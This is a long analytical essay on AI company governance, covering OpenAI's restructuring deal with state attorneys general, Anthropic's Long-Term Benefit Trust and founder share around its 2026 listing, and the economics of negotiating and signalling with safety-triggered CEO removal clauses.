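Employees at OpenAI had the most leverage in November 2023, when they were about to sell shares. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had backed Sam Altman for the money. A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman disagreed, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included", the former employee said, adding that many colleagues signed because they thought the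 company would otherwise die. One anonymous account can't establish why 700 people signed, but both the money and the fear for the company would have strengthened their threat to leave.

Cloud partners seldom need voting rights to influence an AI company. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock, Lichtenberg reports. But Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a press report that thezvi quotes. These commitments total $252 billion, so a long safety pause would be very expensive for Anthropic, whoever sat on its board. Google also has some influence as a lender. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing, which cut the further financing Anthropic could request from $20 billion to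 $10 billion.

### OpenAI's deadlines, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on unusual terms. Investors could reportedly turn their stakes into debt if the company did not restructure within two years, which would have left OpenAI owing money it had planned to spend on chips and staff. In December it announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation but no longer control it. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, then put in $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete.

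These conditions gave investors strong influence over OpenAI's structure without a seat on its board. They also gave management an argument to make to regulators. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter dated 15 May, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its existing structure. The money OpenAI did secure was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Obsolete points out that the press had described the 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both could be true if cautious investors stayed away and the rest wanted more stock than was on offer. But OpenAI had itself agreed to the deadlines, so they were weak evidence that the public needed the change.

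The deadlines also gave the attorneys general more leverage. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity based in California, and both states' attorneys general could go to court to protect its assets. Even a lawsuit they might lose could have cost OpenAI billions if it lasted past the deadlines. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have understood this. In the letter, they chose not to press their arguments about the limits of the California office's authority during what they called "productive cooperation".

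In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It attributed the decision to internal deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk was suing over the same plan at the time, and former employees had filed a brief supporting him, so nobody outside the talks can say how much the regulators contributed to the reversal.

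### Which terms the attorneys general obtained

The May 2025 letter is a useful baseline because it lists what OpenAI was already offering five months before it signed the memorandum with California.

| Term | OpenAI's offer in May 2025 | The memorandum of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit can remove them | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit must consent to a sale or a change of mission | Yes | Yes |
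| Directors' duty on safety and security | Balance the mission with stockholders' and other interests | Consider only the mission |
| Safety committee that can halt a release | Not mentioned | Preserved |
| Nonprofit directors from outside the company's board | Not mentioned | One at the start, a second within a year |
| Advance notice of major changes to the attorney general | Not mentioned | 21 days |

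OpenAI had offered the first three rights by May. The regulators may still have influenced them, since OpenAI was talking to the regulators when it dropped its December plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The later additions probably came from the remaining months of negotiation. The notice requirement almost certainly did, because it mainly benefits the attorney general. OpenAI might have volunteered some of the other additions, since its lawyers had written that details remained open and the committee already had its powers in 2024.

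The change in the directors' duty was the largest concession. Obsolete reports that Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, had suggested that the new company's charter put the mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general secured this only for safety and security issues. On all other issues, the directors still have to balance the mission against profit.

The memorandum describes the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. OpenAI had drawn the same distinction in its May letter, where it promised the nonprofit "sole power to appoint" directors and "the power to remove" them, so the omission is less likely to be a drafting error.

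Investors also benefited from the restructuring. OpenAI's older structure capped their profits, and its operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make money. The restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock and let directors weigh stockholders' interests on most subjects. Not For Private Gain also noted that OpenAI proposed to abandon its commitment that any artificial general intelligence it created would belong to the nonprofit alone. After the May reversal, SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". This suggests that SoftBank cared more about ordinary stock than about who appointed the directors, or that it didn't expect the nonprofit to use its power. The second explanation is quite plausible because so many people sit on both boards.

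OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. In the negotiations, Microsoft obtained about 27 per cent of the company, a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services, and the changes to the AGI clause. Microsoft had given up its observer seat on the nonprofit's board in July 2024, and OpenAI cited Microsoft's lack of board seats as evidence that Microsoft did not control it under antitrust law. A partner that fears competition regulators may therefore prefer contractual rights to a vote on the board.

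### Anthropic's bargain of 2023

Anthropic's founders wanted a trust to act as guardian, so they had to persuade investors to accept it. Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock by amending its charter at the close of its Series C, a $450 million funding round in May 2023. The board and existing stockholders had to approve the amendment, and the new investors accepted it by investing.

In return, investors got the stockholder override, which Morley and colleagues presented as the investors' safeguard, and a slow start to the trust's power over the board. The slow start also helped Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, when he had to reassure investors after Altman's dismissal later that year.

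The investors also had their own director, elected by the holders of voting preferred stock (the kind start-up investors usually buy). Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board, according to loops. The investors' director could therefore approve these decisions alone, but a bare majority chosen by the trust would always have fallen one vote short, since three directors out of five are 60 per cent and four out of seven are 57 per cent. Anthropic has never published the separate agreement that listed the decisions, so they might have been important or purely financial.

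### The founder share of 2026

By 2026, selling stock had left each founder with a small stake, and investors were eager to buy. Anthropic also needed their money much less than it had in 2023. On 30 June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi reports, so it could probably have postponed a listing if investors had rejected its terms.

The founders appear to have waited until late in the process to ask for votes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus. Legal 500, which later compared the drafts, found no founder stock in the first. On 18 August The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing such stock to balance the trust's powers. Stockholders received the proposal in September, and trading began on 19 November.

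Existing stockholders had good reason to approve. A listing would eventually let them sell their shares, and founder control was no longer unusual. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The preferred investors did lose some influence, because the founders' share now decides the election of all three directors the trust doesn't choose. The terms gave outside stockholders a tie-break when the founders are deadlocked and an end to the share once too few founders remain.

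It is less clear whether the trustees agreed. The founder share did not change the trust's four seats, so it may not have needed the trustees' consent. But thezvi reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interpreted an earlier charter as barring Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while Class T stock exists. If both readings are right, either the trustees accepted the change or some agreement outside the charter already allowed it.

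The trust had only three of its five trustees at the time, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to The Information. The board also had an empty seat. In early October, only three of its six sitting directors were the trust's appointees, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, loops found. If that seat was already empty when the board voted on the founder share, the trust's appointees could not have blocked it by voting together unless Dario Amodei abstained because of his own interest.

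### The points on which a draft turns

Lawyers for a guardian and for a chief executive would probably agree quickly that a leader who lies about safety should be removed. They would spend most of their time on narrower questions.

A small change to the event that triggers a clause can make the clause ineffective. Under its earlier charter, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. One reviewer of that charter would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent. At 50 per cent, a buyer could acquire 49 per cent of the votes without any notice to the trust, but at 2 per cent the company would have to give notice of fairly routine investments. A clause on containment failures has the same problem, so the parties might agree on a low threshold for reporting a failure and a high one for removing a leader.

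Each side also wants a review panel it trusts. If the company picks the panel, the guardian will doubt a finding that clears the chief executive, and if the guardian picks it, the company will doubt a finding against the chief executive. The standard solution in commercial arbitration is for each side to name one member and for those two to choose a third. The parties should agree on the method before any dispute, because once a leader has been accused, every candidate will look partisan.

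The rules on absences and ties can matter as much as the required vote. A chief executive who can break ties benefits from every empty seat on the guardian's side. A guardian could ask that the tie-break not apply to votes on the chief executive's own job, or that an interim director fill any vacancy within 30 days. A leader who expects to stay on good terms with the board could easily agree to either.

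Management usually prefers to keep the terms secret, since people will ask about a published removal clause whenever something goes wrong. A guardian benefits from publication because staff and journalists can then notice a breach. The two sides could publish the clause and the number of reviews each year but keep the evidence confidential. The company has more choice before it goes public, after which securities rules require it to disclose many of its important contracts.

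A listing can also end a term. Start-up investors' agreements on voting and board seats commonly expire when the company goes public, and their preferred stock usually converts into ordinary shares. A removal right set out in either would end just as the company gained thousands of new owners. The trust's right survived because Anthropic put it in a separate class of stock with no expiry date. A drafter who has to use a contract should state that the clause continues after a listing and binds any successor company.

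The right to sue is easy to overlook because it has no immediate effect when the terms are signed. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, so its terms have to say who can enforce it. They reportedly let the company sue, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust may have to resist these same parties, who could sue trustees for ignoring profit but would have little reason to sue them for ignoring safety. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* predicted that most of the power over the trust would come from its unpublished agreement, particularly from this right to enforce it.

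In 2025, OpenAI critic Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that the company's new structure shifted enforcement from public officials to "self interested shareholders". The October memorandum partly addressed his concern, because California's attorney general can enforce it in court. A private guardian could ask for a similar arrangement, with an attorney general or an independent institute named as a party with the right to sue. The guardian would also need a legal budget that management can't cut.

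### A worked trade

Suppose a company has eight non-employee directors, and dismissing the chief executive takes six of their votes, as OpenAI's reported rule would require. The guardian wants to lower this to five after any serious safety failure. The chief executive objects that careful people also have accidents. They agree to a lower vote, but only if a panel finds deliberate concealment. After such a finding, the appointment ends unless five directors vote to keep the chief executive, so four directors can end it by withholding their votes.

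To compare the proposals, assume that each director independently favours dismissal with a probability of 70 per cent after concealment and 40 per cent after an honest failure. (These figures are invented, and real directors influence one another.)

| Rule | Chance of dismissal after concealment | Chance of dismissal after an honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes in every case | 55% | 5% |
| Five votes after any serious failure | 81% | 17% |
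| Four votes after proven concealment, otherwise six | 94% | 5% |

Both sides do better under the trade than under the guardian's first proposal, because the trade makes a dishonest leader more likely to be removed and an honest one less likely.

This holds only if the panel can prove concealment. If it can prove only half of the real cases, the other half stay under the six-vote rule and the chance of dismissing a dishonest leader falls to about 75 per cent, which is worse for the guardian than its first proposal. The panel has to prove about 65 per cent of cases for the guardian to do as well as it would have under that proposal. A guardian that gives up the broad trigger should therefore ask for access to engineers and test records as well as a lower vote threshold.

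### What remains private

Outsiders can see only part of what was negotiated. Neither OpenAI's 2024 investment terms nor its agreement with SoftBank is public in full, and the contract behind the safety committee's approval right is unpublished. Anthropic's trust agreement and investors' rights agreement were still private in early October 2026, and the trust doesn't have to file its agreement publicly. Well before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained that without the terms, nobody could check whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

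Rejected proposals are hard to find. An investor, a director or an attorney general may have asked for a safety-triggered removal clause and given it up in exchange for another concession. The lack of such a clause in the public record therefore doesn't show whether companies refused one or nobody asked for one.

### When such terms are easiest to obtain

People who work on these structures often advise asking for these clauses when a company is founded or when somebody needs an approval. The record better supports asking when somebody needs an approval. OpenAI accepted notice periods and a stricter duty while it needed two attorneys general not to sue. Unilever accepted independent directors at Ben & Jerry's because it wanted to buy the company. Anthropic's trust got its stock two years after the company was founded, in a funding round that both founders and investors wanted to close.

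Founding terms are easy to obtain because few people are there to object, but they can also be easy to remove. OpenAI adopted its profit caps in 2019, when it first took investors' money, and gave them up six years later, when it needed far more.

Anthropic's founder share shows that approvals help leaders as well as guardians. The founders got it when stockholders wanted a listing and the company could wait. The side that can tolerate delay tends to get the best terms, as the regulators did at OpenAI in 2025 and the founders did at Anthropic in 2026.

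OpenAI may have to renegotiate its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes. The attorneys general would not have to agree, and they could ask for a safety-triggered removal clause in exchange.

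## What others infer from such a clause

Most people with an interest in these negotiations never learn what the parties told one another. They see only that a chief executive accepted a removal clause, or that a company has none, and judge the leader by that. Economists call such a choice a signal when others use it to infer something they can't observe. A signal is informative only if it is more burdensome for some types of people than for others.

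### Costly signals and missing terms

Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers can't tell which applicants are productive. In the simplest version, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, perhaps because the second group finds studying easier.

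Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker spends 0.75 on education to earn 1 more. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so doesn't get the education. The employers are right about both groups, even though the education taught nobody anything useful. If they required less than 1 unit, everyone would get it, and if they required more than 2, nobody would, so in either case they couldn't use education to tell the groups apart.

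A promise that commits a company to nothing fails for the same reason. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out. A company with worse intentions could have printed them just as easily.

Kathryn Spier's *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992) explains that someone might leave a useful term out of a contract because asking for protection against a bad event can suggest that they expect it. If a footballer asks for guaranteed pay in case of injury, the club may suspect he is prone to injury, so a healthy player may go without a guarantee he would have liked. In Spier's model, writing and enforcing terms also has a cost, and contracts end up less complete than they would be if both sides had the same information. A board might therefore want a safety-triggered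 removal clause but never ask for it, because asking could look like an accusation.

### A numerical example

Suppose that accepting a removal clause is worth 10 to a chief executive, because investors, staff and regulators trust the company more. Removal would cost the chief executive 100. The trigger fires for a careful leader with a probability of 5 per cent and for a careless one with a probability of 20 per cent. The expected cost is the probability times the loss, which is 5 for the careful leader and 20 for the careless one. Only the careful leader accepts. (All the numbers are invented.)

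| Version of the clause | Expected cost to a careful leader | Expected cost to a careless leader | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 20 | Only the careful leader |
| False alarms add 8 percentage points for both | 13 | 28 | Neither |
| An easy override cuts the loss to 40 | 2 | 8 | Both |
| Both changes together | 5.2 | 11.2 | Only the careful leader |

If half of all leaders are careful, an observer who sees a leader accept the original clause can be certain the leader is careful. If the clause is easy to override, leaders accept it whether or not they are careful, so the observer still puts the chance that the leader is careful at one half.

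The last row shows that a trigger that often fires by mistake can still separate the two types if the penalty is milder. This is another argument for suspending a leader's authority over models before considering dismissal, although the range of penalties that works is fairly narrow. With the extra false alarms, the loss has to be between about 36 and 77 for the careful leader to accept the clause and the other type to refuse it.

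The benefit of 10 also depends on how other people react. Investors who care only about profit may see a cautious leader as bad news. If their reaction cut the benefit to 4, the careful leader would refuse the original clause too.

A more serious problem is that leaders act on their own estimate of the risk. A careless chief executive who wrongly puts the chance of triggering the clause at only 5 per cent will accept it as readily as a careful one. Many people are careless because they underestimate risks, so a leader's acceptance of a clause may be better evidence of confidence than of care.

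The loss from removal also varies among leaders. Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job within days of his dismissal, and a founder would keep existing shares. If the loss is 40 for a famous founder and 100 for a hired manager, a careless founder faces an expected loss of 8 and accepts the clause. Observers should therefore compare leaders in similar positions.

A clause that both careful and careless leaders accept may still be worth having. In the example, it would be triggered four times as often for the careless ones. But if the clause is a poor signal because it is easy to override, it is also less likely to remove anyone.

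### Who raised the subject

Outsiders can learn most when a leader offers the clause unasked, particularly before anything has gone wrong. The offer suggests the leader doesn't expect to be found at fault. But the leader may only want goodwill during a funding round, or may know that the board would never use the power. An offer that includes a strong guardian and a hard override is more persuasive because a leader who turned out to be careless would have more to lose by making it.

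Boards often demand the clause for routine reasons, such as a request from a new investor or the renewal of the chief executive's contract, though people may suspect that the board has found a problem. Acceptance is weaker evidence of care when the board demands the clause. If a job worth 30 to the candidate depends on accepting, even a careless candidate will agree, because the expected loss from the clause is only 20.

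Refusing the clause suggests that a candidate expects to trigger it, though a careful person might also refuse because the wording is vague or the review panel seems biased. If ten careless candidates all refused, and five of ten careful ones refused because they disliked the drafting, a board that treated refusal as proof of carelessness would be wrong about a third of those who refused.

The board can learn more about a candidate's objection by making the clause more precise. A candidate who objected to "serious safety failure" may accept a clause limited to knowingly falsifying a report. Refusing the narrower clause would be much more worrying. The board can also reduce the problem Spier described by including the clause in its standard terms before it chooses a candidate, so that nobody can take the request personally.

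### Investors

Investors seem to have paid less attention to Anthropic's governance than one might expect, given its unusual design. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing. Few of them asked about the governance structure, which he considered a crucial asset. He believed Anthropic would choose safety over making money and thought this might deter some investors. His callers may not represent investors generally, and they may have asked lawyers about governance instead.

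The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has been more concerned about who controls the votes. In 2026 it wrote a letter objecting to Elon Musk's dominant voting power at SpaceX. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said the council would "wait and see" on Anthropic, though he added that the founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves". The council might have responded more mildly to Anthropic because of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or because seven founders share the votes instead of one person dominating them.

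Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook treated governance mainly as a possible source of bad news. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 and estimated that the filing could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Two of the open questions were whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status.

The risk factors in a prospectus are a poor guide to what a company intends. UA.News reports that Anthropic warned its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy stockholders' shares) more difficult. SpaceX's prospectus likewise disclosed Musk's control of its board. A company can face a lawsuit for omitting a serious risk but is unlikely to face one for listing too many, so careful and careless companies both have reason to include such warnings.

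The warning about mergers is justified, because investors in a public benefit corporation may miss out on a takeover at a high price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that Twitter's directors would have had a duty to accept Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. However, few buyers could afford a company of Anthropic's size.

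Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital thought enthusiasm for the shares was inevitable despite the uncertainties. "You have to own it", he told DT Next. "The question is at what price?"

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a removal clause, a safety trigger or a guardian on an AI company's share price. The effect can't be measured from Anthropic's listing either. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed the next day at $88.91, according to Zinner, a fall of about 20 per cent. The governance terms did not change over those two days, and shares in other AI companies also fell sharply that week. A governance discount of 1 per cent would have been worth about $14 billion at the valuation expected before the listing, but it would have been undetectable among price movements that large.

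A convincing study would need a listed company that unexpectedly changed one of these terms on a day with little other news, and some similar companies for comparison. Anthropic's founders arranged their special votes while the company was still private, so there was no stock price to show how investors first reacted. The offer price of $83 doesn't show how investors valued the votes either, because buyers were paying for the business and its governance together.

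### Employees

Employees need fewer signals about a leader they already work with, but they may still want to know whether the company will tolerate dissent. The trust has not prevented a falling-out with people who share Anthropic's concerns about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split with the movement that helped create the company. DT Next reports that some Anthropic staff have also called for the company to train new models more slowly. These critics probably judge Anthropic mainly by how fast it builds models, and the trust has not visibly changed that pace.

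People who have worked at the company disagree about it. Underwood is confident in it, but NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports that other former employees said it was hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk when talking to colleagues. A company where everyone takes the danger seriously may still discourage staff from saying that its plan for handling it is wrong. If so, a clause that protects reports of safety failures would reassure staff more than one that lets the trust replace directors.

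Employees can also draw conclusions from who gets a vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that holders of Anthropic's employee voting stock lose it if they join a competitor. The rule has an obvious innocent reason, since no company wants a rival's staff voting on its governance. But people who leave over safety often go to another AI developer because their skills are useful there, so the rule would take votes from some of the employees most likely to support the trust against management.

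### Regulators and rivals

Regulators can often demand the documents, so they have less need to guess. For example, California's attorney general receives the unpublished contract behind the OpenAI safety committee's approval right. The attorneys general obtained further conditions from OpenAI, which suggests they did not think the nonprofit's control of the board was enough by itself.

The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. She was less reassured by the directors who sit on both boards, because "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A regulator who shared her view would give little weight to those directors' power to remove a leader.

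Dario Amodei has used Anthropic's trust in an argument about government control. In 2026, an interviewer for Bloomberg Originals asked him why the US government shouldn't take over the company to make sure its tools were safe. Amodei said he was afraid of either companies or the government having the technology, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. He described the trust as part of a middle course and said it can remove most of the board and, through the board, remove him.

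Anthropic's trust didn't keep the government from intervening. TweakTown reports that the government banned exports of the company's Mythos-class models after Amazon, an Anthropic investor, warned the White House about the models' vulnerabilities. By that account, officials were responding to what the models could do, which a better board would not have changed.

There is very little evidence of how rivals read these terms. If a clause could make Anthropic stop, its rivals would have less reason to fear being left behind, but they could also use the pause to overtake it. However, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the whole industry does. The company also claimed that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. Competitors who read those passages would probably conclude that the trust is unlikely to hold Anthropic back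 for long.

### Whether Anthropic's trust is a credible signal

Amodei's statement that the trust can remove him through the board is consistent with the prospectus and is some evidence about the rules. It is almost no evidence about his character, because he gave up very little by saying it and a careless chief executive with the same trust could have said it too.

In 2023, before the trust had its majority, Anthropic's general counsel reassured investors that a dismissal like Altman's could not happen there. Investors feared that a few directors might suddenly remove the chief executive, while the public had reason to fear that nobody could. A company that wants to reassure both groups has a motive to be vague about how strong the removal power is.

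One reason to treat the trust as a real signal is that Anthropic's founders gave outsiders the right to choose four of seven directors. Musk kept that kind of power for himself at SpaceX. Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic on the trust, say the company wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still earning profits. A founder who expected to behave carelessly would have had more to lose by giving up that power.

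The choice of trustees is also some evidence that the trust is serious. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who has a considerable reputation to lose. If he resigned in protest, investors and journalists would notice. He is an economist, though, so his presence is weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are safe.

The promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 per cent of their wealth is also expensive, but it signals generosity rather than caution. A generous person can be reckless with a dangerous technology, particularly if they expect the profits to do a great deal of good. Others want to know whether Anthropic's leaders would stop even if they stood to lose by it.

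Critics such as AI Lab Watch doubted that the trust could make Anthropic's leaders stop. While the trust agreement was secret, outsiders could not estimate how much a leader risked by accepting the arrangement, so in the example they could not tell whether the loss was 100 or 40. On 7 October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement that might bind the trust.

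Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them, so critics can no longer say that the trust's terms are secret. It is less clear whether the filing included the voting agreement that loops wanted. Anthropic published the trust's terms only when it was selling shares to the public, which limits how much credit it deserves for openness. But outsiders can now argue about what the terms do instead of whether they exist.

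Those terms seem to have become less favourable to the trust. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If that is right, the arrangement would be close to the third row of the table, where both types of leader accept because the override is easy. Jesse Fried told DT Next that a founder-controlled committee can also help overrule one of the trust's four board appointments. He called the trust's authority "watered down", though he did not think the changes "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

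Fried may be right about most decisions, but the committee matters a good deal for a dismissal. If the other three directors opposed dismissing Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it, so a committee that could keep even one determined critic off the board might protect him completely. Rijo also reports that two charities have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. The proxies add little on general matters, where the founders already have a majority, but they could help him in any vote that counts ordinary shares separately.

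The founders' request for special votes probably reveals little about them. Spier's argument suggests viewing it with suspicion, since people who ask for protection may expect a fight, but such votes are common enough that lawyers would have raised the subject with any founder. The weakening of the trust's position is more informative, because protecting the founders from public investors did not require it.

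The trust's conduct can also be read in more than one way. One of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned from the board in May 2026, weeks after the trust's appointees first became a majority. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The trustees may have struggled to find someone without a conflict of interest, and loops thinks Kreps probably left because of one. But trustees who expected to need their majority soon would have moved faster to fill the seat, especially as Amodei could break ties while it was empty.

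The trust is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's founders were willing to accept some outside control, but much weaker evidence that they would accept it in a serious dispute. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". If the trust's directors ever forced a long, expensive delay on reluctant management, and the founders and staff then left the trust's powers intact, outsiders would learn more from that than from any of the agreements.

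## What makes companies adopt or avoid such clauses

Anthropic published its trust's terms in October 2026, so another company that wants a guardian can start from those. Most contract terms spread this way, because lawyers prefer to adapt something that has worked before. Nobody has published a safety-triggered removal clause for them to adapt.

### Why new terms spread slowly

In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner describe two advantages of using established contract terms. When many companies have already used a term, lawyers have found its mistakes, courts have ruled on its meaning, and investors understand it, which Kahan and Klausner call learning benefits. A term also brings network benefits if other companies keep using it, because a lawsuit against any one of them will help settle its meaning for the rest.

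The first company to adopt a new clause gets few of these benefits and pays most of the costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies would each gain 4 from a removal clause. The first to adopt it pays 6 for drafting, legal uncertainty and explanations to investors, and each later company pays 2. If all five adopted the clause, together they would gain 20 and pay 14, but the first would lose 2, so no company goes first. An outside sponsor could cover that loss by paying 2 of the first company's costs, but each company would still do better by waiting for another to go first, unless the sponsor paid 4.

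Anthropic has accepted some of this cost. The cover of its prospectus states that "we have a novel capital and corporate governance structure", and UA.News reports that the company knew of no direct precedent among public companies.

Lawyers also keep old terms that have become dangerous. Many government bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, a promise that the debt will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000 a Brussels court relied on one to let a hedge fund block Peru's payments to its other creditors. Many specialists thought the court had misread the clause, yet governments went on issuing bonds with much the same wording for over a decade. They revised it widely only after American courts used the clause against Argentina. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) uses this clause to show how a term can lose its meaning through repetition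 and still stay in contracts.

This research explains bond contracts better than AI companies. Governments issue hundreds of similar bonds, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and those companies rarely rewrite their charters. Network benefits among so few companies would be small even if all of them adopted the clause.

### Two terms that did spread

A collective action clause lets a large majority of a bond's holders, often 75 per cent, change the payment terms for all of them. Bonds under English law commonly had such clauses, but under New York law a government usually needed each holder's consent to reduce what it owed that holder. A few funds could therefore reject a restructuring that nearly everyone else had accepted and sue for the full amount.

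Argentina's default in December 2001 made this problem urgent. The International Monetary Fund had just proposed a kind of bankruptcy procedure for countries. The US Treasury preferred to change the bond contracts, and a working group of the G10 group of rich countries drafted model clauses in 2002. Mexico used a collective action clause in a $1 billion New York bond in early 2003, and its interest rate was not obviously higher as a result. By 2004, more than 90 per cent of new international government bonds by value had these clauses, according to the IMF.

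The risk of going first may have been partly imaginary. Mark Gugiatti and Anthony Richards, economists at Australia's central bank, found that several governments had used such clauses in bonds issued under New York law before Mexico did, and that investors had hardly noticed.

The second term appeared in merger agreements. Sellers have long made representations, or statements of fact, about matters such as unpaid taxes and pending lawsuits. After the reports about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, some buyers also asked for a representation that nobody had accused the target's senior executives of sexual misconduct within a stated period. If the statement is false, the buyer may be able to recover money or withdraw from the deal.

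In August 2018, Bloomberg could identify only a handful of public deals with this "Weinstein clause". Later American Bar Association surveys of private deals found it in a sizeable minority. No complete count exists because most private companies never publish their merger agreements.

| | Collective action clause | Misconduct representation | Safety-triggered removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Argentina's default | The Weinstein reports | The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, though OpenAI's crisis of 2023 pushes the other way |
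| Sponsor | The US Treasury and other finance ministries | Buyers and their lawyers | None known |
| Template | The G10's model clauses | One more line in an existing list | None known |
| Official pressure | The threat of an international bankruptcy procedure | Little | Mostly for audits and disclosure |
| Who gives something up | Bondholders who might hold out | Sellers with something to hide | The leader, who may control the vote |

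The last row lists the largest obstacle for AI companies. Mexico's government wanted an easier way to restructure its debts, and buyers in mergers wanted to avoid paying for a scandal. In both cases somebody with bargaining power gained from the new term. At an AI company, the person whose job is at stake often has a large say in whether the company adopts the clause.

The misconduct representation suggests an easier first step. Investors and business partners already ask AI companies for long lists of representations, and could add one about safety. An invented example:

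> *To the Company's knowledge, no executive officer has in the past three years knowingly withheld a Containment Failure from the Board.*

This would make the company's lawyers ask its executives the question before every large deal, though it would not remove anyone. An investor who later found the statement false would have a claim against the company and a good reason to demand a new leader.

### Capital, founders and the memory of 2023

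One investor could do a lot to spread a new term. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capital firms following the lead investor into AI companies, and cite a guide that says the lead investor usually buys 30 to 80 per cent of a funding round and sets its economic terms. Others might accept a safety clause the lead investor negotiated. But when investors are afraid of missing out, a company can easily replace one who insists on a condition the company dislikes.

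Anthropic's listing is evidence that unusual governance does not deter investors. With its trust in place, the company raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion in a private placement with six technology companies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Tech Portal. But investors may have accepted the trust because they didn't expect it to cost them money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It will probably need to raise money again, and a clause that could suddenly remove its chief executive would give lenders and investors another worry.

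Timing puts similar pressure on OpenAI. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) points out that Anthropic could gain an advantage by listing first if investors later decide they already own enough AI stock. OpenAI would then be selling shares to hesitant buyers, and would rather offer them terms they recognise.

Founder control is a familiar term. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) traces shares with extra votes from Facebook's 2012 listing to more recent ones such as Figma's. But Musk's veto over his own removal at SpaceX goes beyond the usual version, and Anthropic's founder share seems to have no exact precedent. Both companies accepted the uncertainty of a new term because the people in charge wanted it, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason they have no safety-triggered removal clause.

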